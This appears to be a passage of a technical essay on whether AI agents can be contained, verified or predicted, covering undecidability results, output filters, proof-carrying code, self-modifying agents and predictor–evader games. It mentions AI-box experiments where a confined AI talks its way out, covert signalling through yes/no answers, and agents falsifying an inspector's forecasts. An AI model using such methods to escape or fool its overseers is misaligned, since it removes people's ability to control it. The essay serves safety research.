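*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to AI. It considers a containment program that lets an AI act only if the action will not harm people. The program would need a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether the AI program R does harm given the state of the world D as input. The paper then describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program and afterwards carries out a harmful routine. Applying a correct checker to HaltHarm would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

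This shows that no program can judge every R and D. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal machine. They conclude that containment is incomputable and that people must accept, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the paper, calls the containment algorithm "unusable".

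The added assumption, that the machine can simulate a universal machine, is too weak to make harm undecidable. A laptop with enough memory satisfies it, because it can run any program it is given. Harm becomes undecidable only if it also depends on the simulated program's result. For example, a drug pump's software could run any program a nurse typed in and display the result, but never use it to set a dose. A short proof could still show that the software never orders an overdose, even though it can simulate a universal machine.

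A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe will make errors, but only by rejecting safe programs.

### Choosing a program that comes with a proof

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, replies that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas people who build AI systems want to know about particular ones. These two statements are compatible:

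- No checker gives the right answer for every program.
- There is a program p, and a proof that p is safe.

In the same way, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, and notes that researchers have verified a whole operating system.

However, the designer has to pick a program that she can prove safe for all its inputs. Picking a particular program isn't enough, because HaltHarm is a particular program and no checker can tell which inputs make it dangerous. An engineer would reject the pump program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, even without knowing whether the conjecture is true, because controlling a pump doesn't require number theory.

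CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues distinguish between arbitrary and particular programs, and that this is why they assume a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs. It answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this answer. They note that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so restricted, because it needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. This objection is more serious than the theorem, but it is a prediction about engineering. A program in an unrestricted language can have a very simple proof, like the program that doubles whole numbers. But nobody has yet produced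 a superintelligent program with a proof of safety, and CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, so that the architecture guarantees alignment. They would also require that the system always halt. Designers would have to prove that the operations stay safe in combination, since two doses of a drug that are safe separately can add up to an overdose.

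A designer who can't prove her program safe can rewrite it in a form that is easier to reason about. Someone who receives a trained neural network is in a worse position, because nobody chose its billions of parameters to make a proof possible, and a proof may not exist.

### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to Alfonseca's paper on different grounds. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on a program's outputs, and he thinks that many of the traits people want in an AI also depend on how the program works. For example, a program might write a secret to its memory, erase it and then output something harmless. Someone watching the memory could learn the secret, even though the program's outputs are the same as those of one that never stored it.

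Speed is another such trait. Fox imagines an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that needs a minute to compute the best choice is useless here. He conjectures that intelligent machines and moral machines must work within time limits, and he proves that Rice's theorem does not apply to traits that include such limits. He concludes that it remains open whether these traits are undecidable.

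He is right about Rice's theorem, but a direct reduction from the halting problem can still work. Consider the trait of answering quickly and never ordering an overdose. For any T and I, someone can write a pump program that does the following when its record of past readings is n characters long:

1. Run T on I for n steps.
2. If T has halted by then, order 3 units. Otherwise order 0.

This program always answers quickly, but it will order an overdose for some record if and only if T halts on I. So the trait is undecidable, even though Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. The argument about HaltHarm is also a direct reduction and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable, so his result doesn't give designers a general checker, and they still have to look for particular programs with proofs.

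### The output filter

A designer can get a proof about a program she doesn't understand by putting it inside one that she does. Every hour, the outer program in the pump could do this:

1. Run the inner program on the latest readings for at most one second.
2. If it has output a dose from 0 to 2 units, order that dose.
3. Otherwise order 0.

The pump program never orders more than 2 units, because only steps 2 and 3 order anything, step 2 orders at most 2 units, and step 3 orders 0. This proof is the same whether the inner program is ten lines long or a superintelligence. It doesn't require knowing whether the inner program would ever halt, because the outer program stops waiting after a second.

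By Rice's theorem, no checker can tell for every inner program whether it stays within the limit. The filter makes such a check unnecessary. If the inner program always outputs a permitted dose in time, the filter changes nothing. The filter can also keep a record of outputs and enforce limits across them, such as 20 units a day.

A permitted dose may still cause harm. Two units could be dangerous for a patient who hasn't eaten, and a patient who depends on the pump could die if the inner program keeps failing and the filter keeps ordering 0. To permit only doses that won't harm this patient, the filter would have to predict how the patient's body will respond. The short proof requires a permitted set that a simple program can check, and such a set usually matches the harmless outputs only roughly.

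The mismatch is greater for an AI that talks to people. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. A filter can easily enforce this, but people may act on the answers, and a long series of them could carry any message, since eight are enough to encode a letter. Fox cites five experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and chatted with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky got out in three of them, using only messages the rules allowed.

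The proof covers only the code. It assumes that the inner program can't change the filter, that the computer runs the filter correctly, and that the pump's motor delivers the dose the program specifies.

### Proof-carrying code

A filter checks an agent's outputs while the agent runs. In proof-carrying code, developed in the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

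For example, a supplier could send the hospital a new pump program with a proof that the program never orders a dose above 2 units. The hospital's computer checks each line of the proof. The check always finishes because the proof is finite. If a step is wrong or the proof is missing, the hospital doesn't install the program.

Undecidability isn't an obstacle here, because the hospital never has to decide whether a program is safe when it comes without a proof. The supplier has to find the proof, and the hospital can check it without trusting the supplier or understanding how the program chooses doses. However, the hospital will reject some safe programs because they have no proof or because the proof is too long to check.

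### Agents that rewrite themselves

A proof about today's version of an agent may not cover tomorrow's. In a preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can persistently certify a general intelligence as safe. He represents self-modification by a function Φ that turns each program into its next version. Φ can be any function that a program can compute for every input, subject to three assumptions:

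- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.

He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves that program's status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The third assumption excludes simple rules such as never ordering an overdose, because a silent program obeys them, but he could probably prove the result without this assumption.

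Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when people know the current one is. He therefore claims that persistent certification is possible only once a system stops changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs whose current safety is unknown, and the undecidability may come entirely from those programs.

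His own example shows the problem. There, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ turns every program into one that gives no output for any input other than 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right about it. Only the safety of the current version is undecidable.

A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe. Suppose the pump's nth inner program plans n hours ahead, and every version sends its doses through the same filter. The system's computations may never stop changing, but the three-sentence proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict Φ to certain permitted changes, though he says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. An agent could also adopt a new version only after a fixed checker has accepted a proof of its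 safety. Such an agent might get stuck at its current version, but it would never adopt an unsafe one. If it can replace the checker as well, the proofs face problems of self-reference.

The preprint also replies to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that people can in principle check a property on one finite machine, but uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can check every property on all finite machines. Again, a designer needs to prove only one property, and the filter's proof holds on any machine that runs the filter correctly.

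Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. He considers an inspector who tests finitely many inputs at each stage and approves the system if all the outputs are right. He shows that some sequence of programs will pass at every stage and always be wrong about inputs the inspector didn't test. But he extends this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that it can inspect only part of the system's behavior. A verifier that reads the program isn't limited in this way, because a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

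### Modelling the world

A proof that the pump never orders more than 2 units doesn't show what will happen to the patient's blood sugar. Since 2024, researchers working on guaranteed-safe AI have proposed extending proofs to such effects. Their proposals combine a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right.

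Andrew Dickson objects to these proposals on the grounds that nobody can model the world well enough to get strong guarantees. Even for the pump, a model would have to include the patient's meals, exercise and illnesses, and sensor faults. Someone would also have to measure the patient's present condition, since a correct model gives wrong predictions from wrong starting values. If the model leaves out an infection that changes how the patient responds to insulin, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the patient.

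Designers can partly address this by using a model that allows for a range of outcomes. The model could include every blood sugar level within a wide range instead of predicting a single one, and the verifier could require the dose to be safe across the whole range. This may work for a pump, because doctors can measure how much patients vary. It is much less promising for an AI that advises governments or talks to millions of people, because the model would have to cover how all those people might respond.

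### Proving intentions without proving results

According to Hibbard, Legg offered a proof on his blog in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI design that could be proved to stay friendly toward people even as the AI kept changing indefinitely. He replied that he was trying to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions, not what it would achieve.

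Hibbard thought this reply failed because an AI's intentions have to be implemented in a physical machine. Proving that the intentions will stay within some limit therefore requires proving that the AI can keep part of the physical world within a limit. If the claim about the physical world can't be proved, neither can the claim about intentions.

Legg's argument may not have held up. A post on the blog Nintil reports that he once thought he had a proof sketch showing that provably friendly AI is impossible, but it turned out not to be solid. A reader of the post suggested getting around such arguments by taking the AI's power as given and proving only that if it is powerful, it is safe.

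Hibbard is right that a proof about a program applies to a machine only if the machine runs the program correctly, but that assumes much less than a model of the whole world does. Engineers can test a computer, shield it and run three copies that check one another, but they could not prove that an AI will cure a disease without knowing how the disease works. Yudkowsky could therefore accept Hibbard's point and still aim for a proof that assumes only that the hardware works.

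The assumption about hardware is harder to defend for an agent that acts freely in the world. It might damage its own computer by accident, or persuade a technician to change its code. Whether its intentions last would then depend on its actions and people's responses, and a proof about its code alone can't cover those.

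## How much computing power does it take to predict an agent?

A predictor who has a deterministic agent's program and inputs can predict the agent by running a copy. But if the predictor's computer is no faster than the agent's, the copy won't finish before the agent acts. Predicting the action in advance takes a faster computer or a shortcut that gives the same answer in fewer steps, and whether such a shortcut exists depends on the agent. If the agent can work out the predictions and react to them, the computing power the predictor needs depends on how much the agent has.

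### Agents that ignore predictions

Some programs can be predicted with far less computation than it takes to run them. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, does about a billion additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints 0 is even easier to predict.

Other programs have no such shortcut. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem is about how the number of steps a program takes grows with the length of its input, and its proof uses another contrarian. Let D be a program that takes any text of n characters, treats it as a program p, and does the following:

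1. Run p on its own text for n³ steps.
2. If p has answered 0 or 1 by then, give the opposite answer. Otherwise answer 0.

Suppose somebody claims that p always predicts D's answer within n² steps. When D receives the text of p, p answers within the n³-step limit and D gives the opposite answer, so p is wrong about this input. If p's text is too short for n³ steps to be enough, padding it with comments can make n large enough. Further padding gives infinitely many inputs on which p fails.

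D takes slightly more than n³ steps, because simulating another program adds overhead. On standard models of a computer, this overhead multiplies the running time by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the running time. So no program substantially faster than D can predict all of D's answers.

The theorem shows that such programs exist, but most slow programs may be nothing like D. It also doesn't show how often a fast predictor of D would be wrong. The errors might all be on texts that nobody would ever give to D, and a predictor could store the right answers for any finite list of inputs. Showing that a particular chess program has no shortcut would require a separate proof, and computer scientists have found such proofs very hard to find.

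In a related argument, Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) show in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that no universal predictor can produce every program's output faster than the program itself does. Such a predictor could also outrun its own fastest way of producing some output, which is a contradiction. They take this to suggest that prediction by algorithm is impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws. But the argument only rules out a predictor that is faster than every program, so astronomers can still calculate an eclipse centuries in advance.

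### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural systems also lack shortcuts. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people rarely need the exact state, and that there may be a shortcut for predicting a less detailed description even if there isn't one for the full description.

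They tested this on cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and at each step its new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules produce patterns that look random, and Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated ones are irreducible.

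Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that the blocks follow. For example, rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. Suppose a block of three cells counts as 1 only if all three cells are 1. Three steps of rule 146 have the same effect on these blocks as one step of rule 128, which is much simpler. Under rule 128, a block stays 1 only if both neighboring blocks are also 1.

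This works because, under rule 146, a run of three or more 1s loses one cell at each end at every step, and shorter runs never combine into a run of three. An observer can therefore predict immediately that a run of 1,001 ones will shrink to a single cell in 500 steps, without knowing what the surrounding cells will do.

They found a rule for the blocks in 240 of the 256 cases. They lacked the computing power to try larger blocks, so they don't know whether the other 16, which include rule 30, also have one. However, 240 overstates how predictable these systems are, because the new rule may be about as complicated as the old one. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that they knew to be provably irreducible. One of their simplifications of it merely reduces 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. Another correctly predicts that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the start, but they admit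 that this prediction is trivial.

They also describe an automaton in which each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but someone who only needs the digits can predict them easily. Similarly, someone can predict that the insulin pump with an output filter will never give a dose above 2 units, even if there is no shortcut for predicting its inner program.

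### An agent that does the opposite

Predicting people is harder if they know about the prediction. Calude and colleagues quote notes of a conversation in which Gödel said that a complete theory of human behavior should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. He concluded that the theory exists and that no mischievous person will ever learn it.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping the prediction secret doesn't solve the problem. He considered a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he chooses. Suppose that this person, the avoider, knows all the information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. Then:

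1. If the information implies that he will choose a certain option, he can work this out.
2. He then chooses a different option.
3. So the information implies either a false prediction or none.

The avoider could also choose at random. With n options, this makes a prediction wrong with probability 1 − 1/n, while working out the prediction and choosing a different option makes it wrong every time. The difference is 50 percentage points with two options and 1 point with 100 options.

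Scriven points out that an avoider with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. If he has two options and two people predict different ones, one of them must be right.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which depends on the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation. If each can do this only by simulating the other, each needs more steps than the other, so they can't both finish.

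Suppose the predictor has time for a million steps and the avoider for 10,000. The avoider runs out of time before he can work out the prediction and falls back on another way of choosing, which the predictor can foresee. If the avoider has the million steps and the predictor the 10,000, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess. Expecting the avoider to do the opposite and reversing her prediction doesn't help her, because a faster avoider would work out whichever prediction she settled on.

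Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is a possible avoider who escapes her, but they also think that for every avoider there is a possible predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single avoider who escapes every possible predictor, which doesn't follow from the first claim. Legg's contrarian sequences (Lemma 3.3) have the same limitation, because each defeats a given predictor but can be learned by another.

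Scriven could instead imagine an avoider with no time limit, who always finishes calculating before he acts. But a predictor could have no time limit either, and both would then calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply does little to help a predictor who has less computing power than the agent, because she is the one who will run out of time. She might still succeed if she knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, since Scriven's argument requires the avoider to know everything she bases her prediction on. Without that information, he may be unable to reproduce her prediction however fast he is. Scriven accepts that a predictor with secret data or a mysterious skill can succeed, but only while the data or skill stays secret.

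### A game between predictor and evader

Hibbard turned the contest into a game with many rounds. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1, and see the other's choice only afterwards. The predictor wins the round if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins. The predictor learns to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point on.

Hibbard's Proposition 1 is about opponents with limited computing time. For any computable time limit that grows with the number of rounds, there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader within the limit. There is also an evader that, from some point on, escapes every predictor within the limit.

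The proof adapts Legg's Lemma 6.2 to opponents that react. As before, the predictor tests a growing list of programs against the record, but these programs are possible evaders. It runs them on the history of its own guesses. The winning evader uses the same method on a list of predictors, then outputs the opposite of the bit it expects the predictor to guess.

This predictor and this evader can't both win when they play each other. That isn't a contradiction, because each exceeds the time limit that it relies on its opponents to obey. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources.

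Hibbard's predictor, like Legg's, has to run a vast number of programs because it doesn't know which evader it is facing. Lewis and Richardson's predictor knows everything about the avoider, so it has to simulate only one opponent. Having an agent's program can therefore enormously reduce the computing needed to predict it.

In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) use the game to measure a predictor's intelligence by how fast the running times of the evaders it can defeat can grow. An evader's running time may depend on what the predictor does, so they count the slowest response to any history of a given length. They prove that no program can compute this measure for every predictor, or even tell in every case whether one predictor scores higher than another. So it may be hard to find out which of two agents is more capable, at least by this standard.

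*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) proves that the game has no equilibrium if both players must use programs that always halt but may choose them at random. Whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them could do better by switching. If a predictor knows the probabilities with which the evader chooses its program, she can store a list long enough to include that program with 99.9 percent probability. She copies the first program on her list and moves on to the next after every error. In 99.9 percent of games, she wins every round from some point on. An evader who knows the predictor's probabilities can do the same to her, so each of them always wants a longer list than the other expects.

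Hibbard's proof requires unrealistic amounts of computing, so he also ran experiments with modest programs. Each player used a lookup table of past sequences to learn its opponent's behavior. The tables usually started at the same size, but a player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually got all the resources and kept them. More frequent random choices could prevent this.

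The experiments are weak evidence about how much a larger table helps. Hibbard gave the winner of each round a larger table, so even a small advantage could grow by itself. A better test would keep the table sizes fixed and measure how often the agent with the larger table wins.

### Automata with 10 and 20 states

In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) work out how much larger a predictor has to be than the agent it is trying to predict, the evader, in one simple setting. Both players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines a machine's action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. The predictor knows how many states the evader has, but not which machine it is.

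If the evader has k states and each player has two possible actions, the predictor needs roughly 2ᵏ states to match it in nearly every round in the long run:

| Evader's states | Predictor's states |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| 20 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |

With more actions, the 2 becomes the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer. For example, if both players have three actions, predicting a 10-state evader takes roughly 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

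Neyman and Spencer prove that this many states is enough by building the predictor from a long list of random sequences of guesses, each slightly longer than k. The predictor tries them on the evader one after another. The evader has only k states, so over k + 1 rounds it must return to one it has already been in. If the predictor's guesses between the two visits were all right, it can repeat them forever, and the evader will repeat the same loop. If any were wrong, the predictor tries the next sequence. A sequence of k random guesses is entirely right with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the predictor needs about 2ᵏ sequences.

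The figures for 10 and 20 states are only a rough guide, because the theorem is about what happens as k grows. For large k, a predictor with about 1.999ᵏ states does almost as well as one with 2ᵏ, since it can accept a sequence with a few wrong guesses. With around 1.5ᵏ states, it can no longer come close to predicting every round. Neyman and Spencer cite a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath, which implies that if the predictor's size grows more slowly than exponentially, its advantage disappears as k increases.

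The predictor needs exponentially more memory than the evader, even when memory is measured in bits instead of states. Counting states can make the requirement look larger than it is, since a machine with 1,048,576 states needs only 20 bits to record which state it is in. An evader with b bits of memory can have 2ᵇ states, and the predictor then needs about 2ᵇ bits. For an evader with 30 bits, that is about a billion bits, which a phone can easily hold. For one with 300 bits, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, twice Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe, which Hibbard quotes.

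More memory can also save time. With 20 states, going through a million sequences could take more than 20 million rounds. A predictor with enough memory could instead keep track of every possible 20-state machine. Each state has 2 possible actions and 20² possible pairs of next states, so there are 800²⁰, or about 10⁵⁸, machines. If the predictor always chooses the action predicted by most of the machines that fit the record, each error eliminates at least half of them. Since log₂(800²⁰) is about 192.9, it will make at most 192 errors. A predictor that already knows which machine it is facing needs only a copy with 20 states and makes no errors.

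Wolfram played the same game with very small automata in *Games between Programs*. There are 22 two-state machines that behave differently from one another. The best two-state predictor matched the others in about 58 percent of rounds on average. The best three-state predictor matched two-state machines in about 80 percent, and the best four-state predictor eventually matched 16 of the 22 in every round. By making random changes to a ten-state machine and rejecting those that lowered its score, he found one that eventually matched all 22. It used different groups of its states for different opponents. Against the 956 distinct three-state machines, it matched about 80 percent of rounds on average.

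These machines are much too small to test Neyman and Spencer's theorem, but a larger predictor clearly helped. Among the three-state machines, however, Wolfram found no strong correlation between a machine's score and the complexity of its behavior.

### Random choices

If an evader tosses a fair coin in every round, any predictor will be right in only half the rounds in the long run, however much computing power it has. Whichever bit the predictor chooses, the coin matches it with probability one half. The coin has to be truly random, though. If the evader uses a program whose output only looks random, Proposition 1 implies that a predictor with enough computing power will eventually beat it.

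A weak predictor who guesses at random between two possible actions will be right half the time on average, even against the most powerful evader.

Outside games like this one, random choices may hurt an agent's performance. A chess program that tossed a coin between a good move and a bad one would lose games, so it can safely randomize only between moves that are about equally good. Knowing the probabilities may also be enough for a predictor. If an agent chooses one option 90 percent of the time, a predictor who always predicts that option will be right 90 percent of the time.

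### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Prediction can fail even if neither player is more capable and both have unlimited computing power. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves this for players who always choose what they expect to be best for themselves, don't know each other's preferences, and learn only from each other's past actions.

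Suppose Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails once a day. If both choose heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, he buys her a milkshake. If they choose differently, Ann buys Ben a drink or a snack. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. A forecast of Ben's choice is good if it comes close to the probability that he will choose heads.

Suppose a cone is worth 2 to Ann, a milkshake is worth 3, and having to buy something costs her 1. If she thinks Ben will choose heads with probability p, she expects 2p − (1 − p) from heads and 3(1 − p) − p from tails. These are equal only when p = 4/7. If p is higher, she will certainly choose heads, and if it is lower, she will certainly choose tails.

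She will almost never be exactly indifferent. After ten days there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so her learning rule can produce at most that many different forecasts. Those forecasts can't depend on her own tastes, because Ben doesn't know her tastes and can't act on them. If her tastes could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of the forecasts exactly equals her threshold is zero. The same is true of Ben.

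So each of them will make a definite choice every day. If Ben forecasts well, he will be nearly sure of Ann's choice and will choose the opposite. If Ann also forecasts well, she will be nearly sure of his choice and will switch to match him. At least one of them must therefore forecast badly.

This simple version, which builds on earlier work by James Jordan, assumes the players care only about today's prize. Foster and Young extend the result to players who also care about the future, in a class of two-player games where one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. In their definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional mistakes. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict, whatever learning rules the players use.

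*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), as published, claims that somebody's forecast is badly wrong "a positive fraction of the time". The abstract of the authors' own version claims that this happens in almost every period, but the published claim is closer to what the theorem establishes.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Foster and Young, following an argument by John Nachbar, doubt that players would usually meet this condition. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each assume the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each will then choose heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so neither behaves like the coin the other assumes.

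The result requires that the players be perfectly rational and not know each other's tastes. If Ann and Ben played for a dollar each time, and each knew the other cared only about the money, each could correctly predict that the other would choose heads with probability one half. The proof also wouldn't apply to a player who was content with almost the best payoff, because she could toss a coin whenever her options were nearly equal.

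An outside observer may also predict how often each player chooses heads in the long run. If Ann and Ben each assume that the other will keep choosing heads as often as before, and choose the best reply, their average behavior approaches an equilibrium of the game. But the observer can't work out from those averages what either of them will choose tomorrow.

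## How good can a weaker reasoner's probabilities be?

Someone who lacks the computing power to work out what an agent will do can still assign a probability to each action. Some methods come with guarantees that hold whatever the agent does, for example that the probabilities will match the observed frequencies in the long run, or that they will predict nearly as well as the best model on a list. But a forecast can meet these guarantees and still give no warning of the action that matters.

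### Calibration is cheap

A novice who gives each of White's 20 possible opening moves a 5 percent chance is calibrated, because the moves she gives a 5 percent chance are played 5 percent of the time. But she would make the same forecast for a grandmaster as for someone choosing moves at random.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) measure how far a forecaster is from this ideal. For each probability she uses, they square the difference between that probability and the fraction of events she assigned it to that happened. The calibration score is the average of these squares, weighted by how often she used each probability, so a perfect score is 0.

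Suppose that it rains every second day. Forecasts of 50 percent every day are perfectly calibrated. Forecasts that alternate between 10 and 90 percent, always leaning the right way, are not, although they are far more useful. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). It is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which is low if the forecaster separates the rainy days from the dry ones:

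| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% alternately | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0% and 100% alternately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the chess example, the novice's 20 forecasts have a Brier score of 0.0475. A player who could narrow White's choice to two equally likely moves would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.025.

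People often fail even to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65 percent chance, but 15 percent came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70 percent chance, but 12 percent came true. The optimists would have been calibrated if they had said 15 percent every time, and they could have done that without knowing anything about any particular country.

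### An agent that sees the forecast

Calibration stops being easy if the agent can react to the forecast. Suppose an inspector announces each morning the probability that an agent will break a rule that day, and the agent breaks it exactly when she announces less than 50 percent. The agent then always breaks the rule on days with low forecasts and never on days with high ones. At least one of these kinds of day must keep recurring, and on those days her forecasts differ from the actual frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

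Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) and Dawid's comment on it showed that every deterministic forecasting system fails like this on some sequence. The sequence is a probabilistic counterpart of Legg's always-opposite sequence. Oakes's version doesn't require the agent to be consistent. For example, when the forecast is 30 percent, the agent breaks the rule with a probability of 80 percent.

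Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), argues that such failures are the norm. After any series of outcomes, an adversary can add a run that goes against the forecasts for long enough to spoil the forecaster's record, and sequences that are typical in a topological sense contain infinitely many of these runs. Yet Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule is certain in advance that she will be calibrated. Belot doubts that rationality can require such confidence.

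However, an outcome can be typical in this sense and still be improbable. If a fair coin decides each day's outcome, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated with probability 1. Belot's result is therefore weak evidence of how often a real agent would defeat a forecaster. That depends on whether the agent sees the forecasts and has a reason to falsify them.

The inspector can protect herself by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a randomized method can be calibrated against any opponent. The agent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but it must act without seeing today's random choice. Their 2011 survey gives a short proof:

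1. Suppose the agent had to reveal its strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices. The inspector could then calculate how likely it was to break the rule each day, and round this to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough period, her expected calibration score would be at most 1/k.
2. For a fixed number of days, this is a finite game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In such a game, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference which side has to reveal its randomized strategy first.
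3. So the inspector has a randomized strategy that she can reveal first and that still keeps her expected score to at most 1/k, whatever the agent does.

The weaker reasoner can make calibrated forecasts without knowing anything about the agent, but doing so takes many rounds. According to Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the calibration error of several known methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many rounds. If the agent sees each forecast before it acts, randomizing the forecasts doesn't help.

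### Stricter tests

Calibration is a stricter test if it must also hold on selected days. Foster and Vohra give the example of a sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. A constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated on all days, and on odd and even days separately. But the day after two 0s is always a 1, so a forecaster who must also be calibrated on those days has to learn to predict the 1.

For any countable list of rules for selecting days, some randomized forecasting method is eventually calibrated on the days each rule selects, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Foster and Vohra credit this result to Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra. The list can even include every rule that a program can apply. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts calibrated this strictly must agree in the long run, which leaves little room for uninformative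 forecasts. But the forecaster knows only that her forecasts will eventually match the frequencies, with no limit on how long that takes.

Suppose that a test ends after a fixed number of days, and that anyone who knew the true probabilities would pass it 95 percent of the time. Alvaro Sandroni proved that some randomized method, using no knowledge of what it is forecasting, would also pass at least 95 percent of the time. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. The theorem only covers passing or failing a single forecaster, so someone choosing between two forecasters can still compare their Brier scores on the same events.

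### Following the best of 1,000 models

A forecaster may have many models of an agent and not know which to trust. Suppose she has 1,000 of them and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the agent in each of 10,000 rounds. A standard method called Hedge works like this:

1. Give every model a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and give its answer.
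3. After the round, reduce the weight of every model that was wrong by about 7 percent.

Her expected number of errors is at most about 186 more than the best model's. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) and similar analyses make no assumption about how the sequence of answers arises.

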